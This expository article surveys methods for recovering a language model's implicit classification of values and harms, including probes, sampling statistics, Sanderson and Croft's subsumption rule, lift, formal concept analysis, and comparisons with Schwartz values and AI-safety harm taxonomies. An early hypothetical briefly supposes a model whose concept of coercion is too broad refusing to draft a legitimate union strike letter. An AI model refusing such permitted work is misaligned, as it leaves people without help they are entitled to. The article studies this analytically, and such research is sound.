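# Recovering a language model's implicit taxonomy of values and harms

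## What is being recovered, and which human taxonomies it is compared with

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developers don't give it a list of moral concepts and their relations. They may later train it to follow written rules, but these cover a limited number of categories, and the model classifies the rest without them. The model still uses words such as "theft", "cruelty" and "loyalty" in regular ways, and those regularities amount to a classification in which some harms are kinds of others and some values are grouped together while others are kept apart. A taxonomy is a set of concepts ordered by the relation "is a kind of", and a model's implicit taxonomy is the one it follows although nobody wrote it down. Work on recovering it draws on linguistics, the psychology of values and interpretability,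 which is the study of what a neural network computes internally.

Blackmail could be classed as a kind of coercion, because a threat forces the victim to act, as a kind of theft, because blackmailers usually want money, or as a kind of dishonesty, because it is associated with fraud. The law of England and Wales reflects all three ideas. The *Theft Act 1968* puts the offence under the heading "Fraud and blackmail" and defines it as an unwarranted demand "with menaces" by someone who seeks a gain or intends a loss to another.

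The choice of parent category matters for cases that nobody trained the model on. Suppose developers have taught a model to refuse help with violent threats, shoplifting and forged documents, but no training example involved blackmail. A user then asks for help writing a message that threatens to publish a colleague's private photographs unless the colleague withdraws a complaint. If the model classifies blackmail as coercion, what it learned about violent threats should carry over, and it should refuse. If it classifies blackmail as dishonesty, it has little reason to refuse, because the photographs are genuine and the message contains no lie. The same is true if it classifies blackmail as theft, because no property changes hands. A model whose category of coercion is too broad might make the opposite error and refuse to draft a union's letter announcing a strike unless wages rise, since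 the letter also backs a demand with a threat. (The Act deals with such cases by exempting anyone who believes both that the demand has reasonable grounds and that the menaces are a proper means of reinforcing it.) These predictions need to be tested separately, because a model may not respond to an act in the way its classification suggests.

### Output distributions, activations, probes and concept directions

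The evidence comes either from the text a model produces or from the numbers it computes on the way.

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, write the probability of the next token, given everything before it, as P(x_t | x_<t). Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. The output distribution is the set of such probabilities over all the texts the model could produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that after "Blackmail is a kind of" a model gives 0.30 to the token "coerc" and then 0.90 to "ion", so "coercion" has probability 0.27. If "theft" has probability 0.09, "coercion" is three times as likely as "theft" in that sentence. The ratio partly reflects how common each word is in any context, so a careful comparison also needs a baseline that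 doesn't mention blackmail.

Researchers can compute exact probabilities only for texts they have written out in advance. There are too many ways of treating blackmail as coercion to list them all, and some commercial services do not release token probabilities. The alternative is to have the model answer the same prompt many times, label each answer and count the labels. Each sampled continuation is called a trajectory. If 200 of 1,000 trajectories are labelled "coercion", the estimated probability is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.013. A label with a true frequency of one in a thousand would appear about once in the same sample, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The results also depend on temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution the model samples from. Under greedy decoding, the model takes the most likely token each time, so repeated runs give the same answer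 and don't show how often it would give others. Somebody, often a second language model, also has to decide what each answer is about, and the labeller's own categories can affect the result.

An activation is the vector of numbers, typically thousands of them, that a model computes at a given layer while processing a text. To look for a concept in a model's activations, researchers collect texts with and without it, such as passages that involve coercion and similar passages that do not, and record the activation h for each. They can then train a probe, a simple classifier that computes w·h + b and labels the concept as present when the result is positive. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two sets. The vector w gives a concept direction, the line in activation space along which texts with and without the concept differ. Subtracting the average activation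 of one set from that of the other also gives a concept direction and takes less computation. Researchers use the angle between two concept directions to measure how closely the model relates the two concepts.

A probe trained to detect blackmail may have learned to detect mentions of money and secrets instead, since passages about blackmail often include them. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the activation, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers add or remove the probe's direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

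### Stated, output and activation taxonomies

"The model's taxonomy" can mean several things. The stated taxonomy is what the model answers to a direct question, such as "Is blackmail a kind of theft?" The output taxonomy is the scheme that best explains what it writes when not asked about categories, including which wrongs it mentions together, which reasons it gives for refusing, and which inferences it assigns high probability. The activation taxonomy is the arrangement of concept directions in its activations. These taxonomies can differ within one model. A model trained on many law textbooks could state the textbook classification of blackmail, refuse blackmail requests in the terms it uses for bullying, and represent blackmail with a direction closest to the one for fraud.

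Some evidence suggests that models' stated values differ from their behaviour, though it concerns how well models follow values, not how they sort them. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of scoring a model on a value. A questionnaire score averages p(y*|x), the probability that the model gives the approved answer y* to item x. A generative score averages F(x, y), where y is a sampled free response to a realistic situation x and F is a recogniser that detects the values expressed in y. Llama-2-70B-Chat and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both from 2023, scored so high on moral judgments and questionnaires that the results hardly distinguished them, but they scored much lower on the free responses. The change of prompts may explain part of the drop. Still, a model that can recite a classification may not use it, just as a model that gives the approved answer to a question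 about values may not act on it.

None of this requires believing that models have moral experience. Ye and colleagues use "psychological construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, not an inner state. But they raise the problem of construct equivalence, which is whether "values" measured in a model are the same thing as values measured in a person. A model's "security" category might include texts that no human respondent would group together, and the shared label would hide the difference.

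### Orderings, cluster trees and distance maps

A recovered taxonomy can also come in different forms, and they do not carry the same information.

The richest of these is a "kind of" ordering, made up of statements of subsumption, in which one concept covers everything that another covers. If coercion subsumes blackmail, coercion is the broader term (in linguistics, the hypernym) and blackmail the narrower term (the hyponym). Subsumption has a direction and is transitive, so if blackmail is a kind of coercion and coercion is a kind of wrongdoing, blackmail is a kind of wrongdoing. A concept can also have several parents, so blackmail can fall under both coercion and theft. A concept lattice, which defines each concept by a set of objects and the attributes they share, is an ordering of this sort.

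A tree of clusters contains less information than a taxonomy with named categories. The usual procedure starts with each concept on its own and repeatedly joins the two most similar concepts or groups until everything is in one tree. Blackmail might join extortion first, and the pair might then join fraud. The branching points have no names, so a label such as "coercion" has to come from the reader. Each concept can have only one parent. The procedure also produces a tree when the data have no hierarchy.

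A map of distances shows how similar each pair of concepts is, but not which of the two is broader. The distance from blackmail to coercion equals the distance from coercion to blackmail, whereas "is a kind of" holds in one direction only. Adding distances to other concepts doesn't solve this, because the same distances can fit opposite orderings. If three concepts lie on a line, with the middle one at distance 1 from each of the others, the middle one could be coercion, between blackmail and kidnapping for ransom, and broader than both. It could also be blackmail, between coercion and theft, because it shares features with each, and if it is a kind of both then it is narrower than both. Some methods infer direction from a map by assuming that broader concepts lie nearer the centre, but then the direction comes from the assumption, not the distances. Asymmetric evidence does help. For example,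 nearly every text about blackmail is also about coercion, while few texts about coercion are about blackmail.

### The Schwartz value circle

To judge whether a model's structure resembles a human one, researchers need a reference structure, meaning the particular human taxonomy or set of human judgments that they hold the model against. For values, a common choice is the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defined basic values as goals that guide a person across situations and vary in importance. As Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, recount, the original theory of 1992 has ten. They run in this order:

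- self-direction (independent thought and action)
- stimulation (excitement and novelty)
- hedonism (pleasure)
- achievement (success by social standards)
- power (status, and control over people and resources)
- security (safety and stability)
- conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms)
- tradition (commitment to inherited customs)
- benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself)
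- universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature)

Universalism adjoins self-direction, which closes the circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and values on opposite sides conflict. The two main oppositions are between openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and between self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) and self-enhancement (power and achievement). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Schwartz (2022) gives power against universalism and tradition against hedonism as examples of conflicts that people nearly everywhere experience.

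The circle shows how close values are to one another, not which values are kinds of others. Psychologists ask people how much various goals matter to them, or how much they resemble a person who holds those goals. They then use multidimensional scaling, which places items with similar answers close together on a plane. For the 2012 revision, Schwartz and colleagues inspected such maps from 344 samples in 83 countries. They stress that the circle is continuous, like a colour wheel, and quote Schwartz's 1992 remark that his partition of it was "arbitrary". Their revision divides the same circle into 19 values, which they tested on 6,059 people in ten countries. A researcher can merge neighbouring values to recover the original ten, or merge further into four groups or two.

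If a model draws the border between conformity and tradition in an unusual place, the error is small, because people's answers contain no sharp border there. Putting power next to universalism would be a serious departure. Finer distinctions can still matter in practice. The original "security" value covers both personal safety and the stability of society, and a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, which Schwartz and colleagues describe, measured the two separately. Concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the view that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for one's own safety did not predict it at all.

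### Moral foundations and morality as cooperation

Moral Foundations Theory sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and later versions add liberty. Psychologists call care and fairness individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and call loyalty, authority and sanctity binding foundations because they hold groups together. The theory does not divide the foundations into finer categories. According to morality as cooperation, a rival theory, moral rules solve recurrent problems of living together, such as caring for kin, returning favours and dividing disputed goods.

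The schemes' categories overlap. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, wrote 140 moral statements for people and models to rank, and labelled each under all three theories. Each statement received exactly one primary Schwartz value but could receive several foundations and several cooperation problems, because a single principle can raise more than one moral concern. The human results come from 35 participants, and Zheng and colleagues treat the structure they found as a reference for that sample and set of statements, not as universal morality.

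### Harm taxonomies written for AI safety

People who test and regulate AI systems have also written taxonomies, organised by what can go wrong. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a set of about 21,000 harmful questions for testing language models, uses three levels: 6 domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories (65 in the full list at the end of the paper). For example, the category "theft" belongs to the task "illegal activities" in the domain Malicious Use. People designed the scheme, but three language models assigned questions from public datasets to the categories, and Li and colleagues kept a label only when all three agreed. Human checkers then confirmed 94.3% of the labels in a sample. Because models assigned these labels, measuring a newer model against them partly compares it with older models.

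The MIT risk taxonomy, by contrast, is meant to organize the many lists of risks that already exist. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications, and *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,725 from 74. The team started with an existing classification that fitted reasonably well, tried to sort every risk into it, and changed the categories where risks did not fit. The result has 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Some of the earlier lists sorted risks by cause and others by the harm done, and these categories would not nest inside each other, so the team gave up on a single hierarchy. A separate causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes each risk, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment.

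Neither scheme settles the question about blackmail. In the MIT scheme, Slattery and colleagues list it under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", as one way of gaining a personal advantage over others. SALAD-Bench has no category for it, and the closest categories are in different parts of the scheme. Threatening or bullying an individual comes under toxic content, scams and theft under Malicious Use, and psychological manipulation under Human Autonomy and Integrity Harms. Li and colleagues describe the task containing psychological manipulation partly as pressuring people to do things they do not want to do. A model that called blackmail a kind of coercion would match that description but not the MIT classification.

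### How far the human schemes disagree

Such disagreement is common. Slattery and colleagues found that the average document in their collection covered 8 of the 24 subdomains and that none covered more than 19. Different documents also used the same word, such as "privacy", to mean different things.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between the experts' scheme and what ordinary users complain about. The researchers took 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, excluding comments, and used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described harm from AI. The model summarised each post, extracted short concepts from the summaries and merged duplicates, leaving 43,000 concepts. It then arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without being given any existing harm taxonomy.

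Two researchers judged whether the Reddit taxonomy covered each of the 24 MIT subdomains. It fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and lacked 3: the centralization of power, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. Among the partial matches, the taxonomy included cyberattacks but not weapons development, and opaque platforms but not uninterpretable models. Some posts did discuss the weakly covered themes, but too few to form a category.

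Rowe and colleagues name four harms as missing from the MIT taxonomy: unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, the use of people's data for training without consent, premature adoption of AI at work, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Their own mapping supports this claim only for grief, which has no MIT counterpart. The mapping pairs the other three with broader MIT subdomains, so they only add detail. User frustration, the largest Reddit category, also has no counterpart. It applies to 45% of the posts, though many of those are routine complaints about usability.

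The mapping also reveals a disagreement about grouping, which matters more for a taxonomy than a missing item does. The Reddit scheme has one category for privacy, with four subcategories. The researchers matched them to MIT subdomains in three different domains:

| Privacy subcategory in Rowe and colleagues | Matching subdomain in Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Exposure and leaks of personal information | Compromise of privacy |
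| Leakage of commercially sensitive data and code | Compromise of privacy |
| Surveillance, tracking and behavioural monitoring | Compromise of privacy; disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale |
| Training on data without consent | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |

The Reddit scheme classifies training on someone's data without consent as a kind of privacy violation, while the MIT scheme places it closest to the displacement of human creative work. A language model that gave either answer would agree with one published taxonomy and contradict the other.

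However, the Reddit taxonomy is only partly human work. Reddit users, who are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, supplied the complaints, but a language model organized them into a hierarchy, under instructions to give each category two to eight subcategories. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how human analysts would have divided the same posts. The model may therefore account for some of the differences in grouping, though the differences in coverage probably reflect what the users wrote about.

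People differ over how to apply even a fixed set of categories. Two of the researchers checked the model's labels on 60 posts, judging whether all, some or none were right, and gave the same verdict 71.7% of the time before discussing their differences. Rowe and colleagues attribute the disagreement to vague posts and to harms with fluid boundaries. A model whose labels differ from one person's about as often may be doing no worse than a second person would.

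## Hierarchies from asymmetric co-occurrence

A broader term should apply wherever a narrower one does, but the reverse should often be false. A researcher can check for this asymmetry by counting how often two topics, such as blackmail and coercion, appear separately and together in a model's answers. The method requires only the model's text, not token probabilities or activations.

Linguists and search-engine researchers tested the idea on ordinary nouns long before large language models existed, and their results show roughly how often it fails.

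### The distributional inclusion hypothesis

One version of the idea compares the contexts in which words appear. A context is another word plus its grammatical relation to the first, such as being the subject of "barks". *The Distributional Inclusion Hypotheses and Lexical Entailment* (Geffet and Dagan, 2005) splits the idea into two hypotheses. If one word entails another, as "automaker" entails "company", all the characteristic contexts of the first word should also occur with the second. Conversely, if all the characteristic contexts of one word occur with another, the first should entail the second.

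Geffet and Dagan tested both halves on about 200 pairs of nouns, taking each pair in both directions. People had judged that entailment held in 113 of the 400 ordered pairs, and 97 of those (86%) passed the inclusion test. But 139 pairs passed altogether, so only 70% of the passes were real entailments. Most of the entailing pairs that failed did so because a word had several senses. "Capital", for example, has contexts that "town" lacks because it also means money. Once Geffet and Dagan allowed for this, over 98% of entailing pairs passed, but more than a quarter of the pairs that passed still weren't entailments. "Valley" passed with "town", because its contexts are typical of geography in general. Inclusion is therefore nearly necessary for a "kind of" relation, but well short of sufficient.

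People also tend to use the most specific word that fits, so broader words may not turn up where the hypothesis expects them. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, point out that hardly anyone writes "the vertebrate barks". They compared many measures of inclusion, similarity and generality on four collections of word pairs, and no single measure did best on all four. On the BLESS collection, the measure with the highest average precision in the top 100 scored 0.54 there and 0.051 over the full ranking. About 5% of the pairs in BLESS consist of a broader and a narrower term, so a random ranking would have scored about the same over the full list.

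*Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications* (Lo, Lam and colleagues, 2023) shows that the direction of inclusion can even reverse with the kind of sentence. In statements about particular cases, "a dog barks" makes "a mammal barks" and "an animal barks" true, so the broader words appear in the contexts of the narrower one. In universal statements, whatever is true of every mammal is true of every dog, so "dog" appears in the contexts of "mammal". Lo and colleagues generated artificial texts of both kinds from a known tree of nouns. On the text about particular cases, a standard inclusion measure separated the true pairs from the rest perfectly, scoring 1.0 where guessing gives 0.5. On the universal text it scored 0.675, and another standard measure scored 0.355, worse than guessing.

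This matters for moral vocabulary because moral principles are often universal statements. If a model writes that all coercion violates autonomy, the claim also applies to blackmail, so "blackmail" may appear in the same contexts as "coercion". Descriptions of particular cases are probably safer to use than statements of principle.

### Sanderson and Croft's subsumption rule

A simpler version looks only at whether two terms occur in the same document. Sanderson and Croft (1999), in *Deriving concept hierarchies from text*, wanted to turn a set of search results into a menu with general topics at the top and specific ones below. They began with a strict rule, under which term x subsumes term y when

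P(x|y) = 1 and P(y|x) < 1.

Every document that contains y then contains x, and some documents contain x without y. Many sensible pairs narrowly failed, because a few documents mentioned y and not x. Sanderson and Croft therefore relaxed the rule to

P(x|y) ≥ 0.8 and P(y|x) < 1.

They chose 0.8 by "informal analysis" of the pairs, so the value has no theoretical basis. They let a term have several parents and removed very infrequent terms. For each query, they extracted about 2,420 terms from the 500 top-ranked documents and compared every term with every other, which produced about 200 subsumption pairs.

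Eight people, six graduate students and two relatives of the authors, then judged pairs of terms from 50 such hierarchies. They said whether each pair was interesting and, if so, how the lower term related to the upper one. For comparison, they also judged pairs that Sanderson and Croft had matched at random, again with the more common term on top.

| Judgment | Subsumption pairs | Random pairs |
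|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 67% | 51% |
| Of the interesting pairs: lower term is a type of the upper | 23% | 8% |
| Lower term is an aspect of the upper | 49% | 47% |
| Same meaning | 8% | 1% |
| Opposite meaning | 1% | 0% |
| Other relation or don't know | 19% | 43% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that about 15% of all the subsumption pairs were "type of" relations, compared with 4% of the random pairs. The rule finds twice as many looser relations, in which one term is an aspect of the other, such as an actor and a movie. In a hierarchy of harms, the corresponding error would put "secrecy" under "blackmail" because secrets usually come up when blackmail does.

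The random pairs did surprisingly well on "aspect of", and Sanderson and Croft attribute this to their having kept the commoner term on top. A line of algebra shows how much work frequency does in the rule itself. Both conditional probabilities have the same numerator, the share of documents that contain both terms, so

P(x|y) / P(y|x) = P(x) / P(y).

When two terms co-occur, the probability of the more common term given the less common one is always the larger of the two conditional probabilities. Co-occurrence shows whether the terms are related, but only their overall frequencies determine which is the parent. Geffet and Dagan report that an inclusion method from earlier work by Weeds and colleagues picked the broader of two words 71% of the time, while picking the more common word was right 70% of the time. If a model often mentioned blackmail and seldom mentioned coercion in any form,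 the rule would never place coercion above blackmail by a clear margin, even if the model answered "yes" when asked whether blackmail is a kind of coercion.

### Applying the rule to a model's answers

For a language model, sampled answers take the place of documents and labels take the place of terms. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write prompts that raise questions about values or harms without asking about categories, and sample many answers to each.
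2. Have a person or a second model label every concept that each answer applies, with no limit on the number of labels.
3. Count the answers that carry each label and each pair of labels.
4. Place x above y wherever the pair passes the rule.
5. Remove the direct link between two labels if a longer path already connects them.

A labeller can mark an answer as being about coercion even if the word never appears, but the resulting hierarchy may come from the labeller rather than the model. If a labeller believes that blackmail is coercion and applies both labels to every answer about blackmail, P(coercion|blackmail) will be close to 1 whatever the model wrote. *Lost in Localization* (2025), which presents a multilingual safety dataset called RabakBench, describes an overlap of this sort. The two labels that most often occur together in the dataset are "Physical Violence" and level 2 of "Hate",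 whose definition already includes violence against protected groups.

A labeller can also leave out the broader label because the narrower one makes it obvious. The same thing happens inside neural networks. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active on any input. They measured how often a parent feature is active when its child is, which is P(x|y) again. In image data they found that a specific feature often suppresses the general one, the way "tennis racket" might suppress "tennis". They call this absorption, and it systematically damaged the hierarchies they tested. With labels, the best way to guard against it is probably to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each concept for each answer, using definitions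 that don't mention the other concepts. Repeating the count with a different labeller would show how much of the hierarchy depends on the first.

Suppose a researcher samples 1,000 answers, and the labeller marks 200 as about coercion and 50 as about blackmail, with 45 marked as both. Then P(coercion|blackmail) is 45/50, or 0.9, and P(blackmail|coercion) is 45/200, or 0.225. The pair satisfies the rule, with coercion as the broader term.

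The relaxed rule can also make two labels subsume each other. If 48 answers carry the label "extortion", 50 carry "blackmail", and 44 carry both, then P(extortion|blackmail) is 0.88 and P(blackmail|extortion) is 0.92. Both are at least 0.8 and below 1, so the rule holds in both directions. It is more sensible to merge such labels as near-synonyms, or to require the reverse probability to be below 0.8.

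Subsumption is transitive under the strict rule, because a subset of a subset is a subset, but not under the relaxed rule. In the invented sample, five answers about blackmail don't carry the label "coercion". Suppose those five are the only answers that involve a threat to reveal an affair. Then "threat to reveal an affair" falls under "blackmail" with a probability of 1, and "blackmail" falls under "coercion" with a probability of 0.9, yet no answer about revealing an affair carries the label "coercion". A reader who follows the links upward would wrongly conclude that "threat to reveal an affair" falls under "coercion". Before removing a direct link as redundant or relying on a chain of links, a researcher should check the counts for the two labels at the ends of the chain.

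### Common labels and lift

A label that applies to most answers will satisfy the rule when paired with almost any other label. Suppose the labeller also marks 600 of the 1,000 answers as describing something illegal, including 48 of the 50 about blackmail.

| Label | Answers with the label | Shared with blackmail | Share of blackmail answers that carry it | Share of its answers about blackmail | Lift |
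|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion | 200 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 4.5 |
| Illegal | 600 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 1.6 |

"Illegal" passes the rule by a wider margin than "coercion" does, but illegality is a property that blackmail shares with burglary, tax evasion and parking violations. It isn't a kind of act, as the genus in a traditional definition of blackmail would be.

Lift corrects for how common label x is by dividing P(x|y) by P(x). It shows how many times more common x is among answers labeled y than in the whole sample. For coercion the lift is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and for illegality it is 0.96/0.6 = 1.6. A lift of 1 means the two labels are unrelated. If 850 of the 1,000 answers were labeled "harmful", P(harmful|y) would average 0.85 for an unrelated label y, which passes the 0.8 threshold even though the lift is 1.

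If 170 of the 200 coercion answers are also labelled illegal, P(illegal|coercion) is 0.85, and the rule puts "illegal" above "coercion" and "coercion" above "blackmail". Step 5 then removes the direct link from "illegal" to "blackmail". The resulting tree looks tidy, but its root is a property. If only 120 of the 200 are labelled illegal, "blackmail" has two parents, "coercion" and the property "illegal".

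However, lift can't be used to separate properties from genera in general. Because P(x|y) is at most 1, lift is at most 1/P(x). For "illegal" in this sample, that maximum is 1.67, only slightly above its actual lift of 1.6. If "wrongdoing" applied to 900 answers, its lift could not exceed 1.11, though blackmail is plainly a kind of wrongdoing. A minimum lift of 2 would remove "illegal", but also any genus that applies to more than half of the answers. And if the labeller had used the noun "crime" instead of the adjective "illegal", the counts would have been identical, although many people would accept crime as the genus of blackmail. Separating properties from genera therefore requires information beyond the counts, such as separate labels for kinds of act and evaluations of acts.

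Lift is also symmetric. The lift of x given y equals the lift of y given x, so it gives no information about direction. It also depends on what else is in the sample, so lifts are comparable only within one set of prompts. If the researcher adds 1,000 answers about gardening, the share labelled "coercion" falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and its lift given blackmail doubles to 9, while P(coercion|blackmail) stays at 0.9.

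Overly common parents are also a problem for features inside language models. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active on 20% of the test tokens and had no discernible meaning. Most of the interpretable, less frequent features were active only when it was, so the conditional-probability rule made it their parent. Lift would not have caught this case, because 1/0.2 gives a lift of 5, higher than the one for coercion and blackmail. Another feature responded mainly to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but the rule made it the parent of a feature that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". This happened because the time feature was weakly active on those political words, and the rule counts any activity above zero.

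Cao and colleagues conclude that the rule is necessary but not sufficient, so they add a second condition. They train a probe to find the child concept's true direction in activation space and require both the child and parent features to point partly along it. In their examples, this removed the meaningless parent and the political child. A researcher who has only text can't apply this check, but can do something similar by reading a sample of the answers behind each link.

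### How many answers the rule needs

In the worked example, the estimate of 0.9 is based only on the 50 answers about blackmail, so the other 950 don't make it more precise. With 45 successes in 50, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96. That includes values below 0.8, so the sample doesn't securely establish that the pair passes. With 90 successes in 100, the interval would run from about 0.83 to 0.94. Collecting 100 answers about blackmail takes 2,000 answers in total if it comes up in one in twenty, and a label that comes up in one in a thousand would need 100,000.

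Prompts that deliberately bring up blackmail take less sampling, but they change the overall frequencies and therefore the lifts. These intervals also assume the answers are independent. If all 50 came from one prompt about a stolen photograph, they would mostly repeat one scenario, and the real uncertainty would be larger.

Rare labels are the most prone to accidental links. If a label appears on only three answers, all three will also be labeled "illegal" by chance about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216). A scheme with 100 labels has 9,900 ordered pairs to test, so accidental links are almost certain unless the researcher sets a minimum count for each label. Reporting the lower end of the interval for each link, instead of only pass or fail, would also show which parts of the hierarchy would hold up in a second sample.

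### Formal concept analysis

The subsumption rule arranges labels that somebody has already chosen. Formal concept analysis, a mathematical method for ordering things by the attributes they share, also produces the categories. It starts from a table called a formal context, with objects as rows and attributes as columns. Here is an invented one for four wrongs, in which the blackmailer wants money:

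| | Deceives | Takes property | Threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | yes | | |
| Fraud | yes | yes | |
| Theft | | yes | |
| Blackmail | | yes | yes |

For any set of objects A, let A′ be the set of attributes that all of them have. For any set of attributes B, let B′ be the set of objects that have all of them. The pair (A, B) is a formal concept when A′ = B and B′ = A. This closure condition means that both lists are complete. Fraud and theft share the attribute "takes property", but they don't form a concept by themselves, because blackmail takes property too. Fraud, theft and blackmail together do form one. Working through every combination gives six concepts:

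- all four wrongs, which share no attribute
- lying and fraud, which deceive
- fraud, theft and blackmail, which take property
- fraud alone, which deceives and takes property
- blackmail alone, which takes property and threatens
- an empty concept with all three attributes, which none of the wrongs has

One concept lies below another when its objects are a subset of the other's or, equivalently, when its attributes include all of the other's. The concept for fraud therefore has two parents, deceptive wrongs and wrongs that take property. A cluster tree would have to put fraud with either lying or theft and lose the other connection.

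The concepts have no names, and a poorly chosen name can mislead. Theft has no attribute except "takes property", so the smallest concept that contains it also contains fraud and blackmail. Calling that concept "theft" would suggest that blackmail is a kind of theft. "Wrongs that take property" describes the same three rows without implying that.

The table also determines which categories can appear. It yields no general concept of threatening wrongs, because the only wrong in it that threatens also takes property. Adding a fifth row for intimidating a witness, which has only the attribute "threatens", creates that concept and gives blackmail a second parent, roughly the category of coercion. Deleting the "threatens" column from the original table makes blackmail indistinguishable from theft. A researcher who finds that a model conflates two wrongs should first check that the table included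 an attribute that could distinguish them.

Formal concept analysis requires exact inclusion, so single errors matter more than they do under the 0.8 rule. If one cell wrongly marks theft as deceptive, theft and fraud have the same attributes and merge. The number of concepts can also reach 2ⁿ for n attributes, and errors in a large table tend to produce many small concepts that differ by a single cell.

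### Reading the table from a masked language model

In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) obtain such a table from a model's probabilities instead of from people. They use masked language models, which learn to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. Their main example is BERT, an early and influential model of this type.

The method starts with a sentence that has one gap for an object and one for an attribute, such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___". Filling in an animal and reading off the probability of each behaviour gives one row of the table, and filling in a behaviour and reading off the probability of each animal gives a column. A single pass through the model returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so the work grows with the number of rows or columns, not the number of cells. Xiong and Staab extracted each of their tables in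 less than a minute. Each item read off must be a single token, which would be a problem for many moral terms. They also describe a version that needs no fixed list of objects and attributes, in which the model generates its own pairs by filling the two gaps alternately.

Because the wording of a sentence affects the probabilities, they write three sentences for each subject. For each cell, they then take either the average of the three results (average pooling) or the highest (max pooling). With max pooling, one apt sentence is enough to register an attribute, but one misleading sentence can also register a false one.

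The last step turns probabilities into yes or no. If p is the pooled probability for a cell, the cell gets a "yes" when

(log p − min log p) / (max log p − min log p) > α,

where the minimum and maximum are taken over the whole table and α is a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the probabilities in a table range from 0.00001 to 0.1. At α = 0.5 the cut-off is 0.001, and at α = 0.6 it is about 0.0025, so a cell with a probability of 0.002 counts as a "yes" at the first setting and a "no" at the second. Xiong and Staab got their best results with this formula at about 0.6, and higher values did little harm.

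However, the cut-off depends on the most extreme cells. If the researcher adds a row containing one very unlikely pair, with a probability of 0.0000001, the cut-off at α = 0.5 drops tenfold to 0.0001, and unchanged rows could gain attributes. The formula also does not correct for common words. If BERT gives "harm" a high probability after every wrong, every row acquires that attribute, the same problem as with "illegal". Dividing each probability by the attribute's average over all rows would adjust for this, as lift does.

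Xiong and Staab tested the method on three tables of known facts and reported two main scores. The ranking score averages 1/rank for the correct answers, so it is 1 if the correct answer always comes first. The F1 score, which also runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of the method's assignments of objects to concepts that were correct with the share of all correct assignments that it found.

| Table | Objects | Attributes | Cells that are "yes" | Best ranking score | Best F1 |
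|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions and official languages | 165 | 45 | 2.59% | 0.842 | 0.709 |
| Animals and behaviours | 354 | 25 | 40.3% | 0.208 | 0.651 |
| Diseases and symptoms | 122 | 33 | 6.76% | not tabulated | 0.611 |

The result for languages is impressive given that a simple baseline, which compared the distances between BERT's internal vectors, reached an F1 of only 0.231. The result for diseases came from BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, and beat a baseline of 0.345. General BERT models scored 0.1 or less on diseases, so the method recovers a structure only when the model was trained on enough text about the subject.

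The results for animals are less convincing. Since 40.3% of the cells are "yes", answering "yes" to every cell would give an F1 of about 0.57 on single attributes. With BioBERT, the distance baseline scored 0.632 on animals and the lattice method scored 0.598 or 0.631, depending on the pooling, although Xiong and Staab write that their method beat the baseline on all three datasets. Wrongs are probably more like animals than like regions, because reference works often state a country's official language explicitly, while few texts say that a blackmailer threatens someone.

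Neither score directly measures whether one concept is correctly placed above another. Xiong and Staab do show part of the ordering for languages. One concept in it, the regions where German and French are both official languages, has no everyday name. It contains Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium, and the European Union is below it because the Union has those two official languages and others. This ordering is correct by the definition, but people wouldn't normally call the European Union a kind of German- and French-speaking country. A lower concept in a concept lattice has all the attributes of the one above it and may have others, but it is a kind of the higher concept only if the shared attributes are the ones that define the category.

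Their proof that counting can recover the true table from enough text also assumes that every sentence comes from filling a pattern with a true pair. This assumption fits text about wrongs poorly, because such text includes accusations, denials and disagreements over the attributes in question.

### Models that only predict forward

Most current chat models cannot use the text that follows a gap. Xiong and Staab suggest adapting their method by moving the gap to the end of the sentence, but warn that this won't suit every subject. It works well enough for "In a case of blackmail, the offender always", where the next word might be "threatens". Going from attribute to object needs a different sentence, such as "A wrong in which someone threatens another person is called", and the two sentences may give inconsistent tables. Probability also spreads over synonyms such as "threatens", "menaces"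 and "intimidates", so a researcher would have to add their probabilities together. Sampling whole answers and labelling them avoids both difficulties. Each cell of the table then holds the share of answers about a wrong that are labelled with the attribute, subject to the sampling errors described above.

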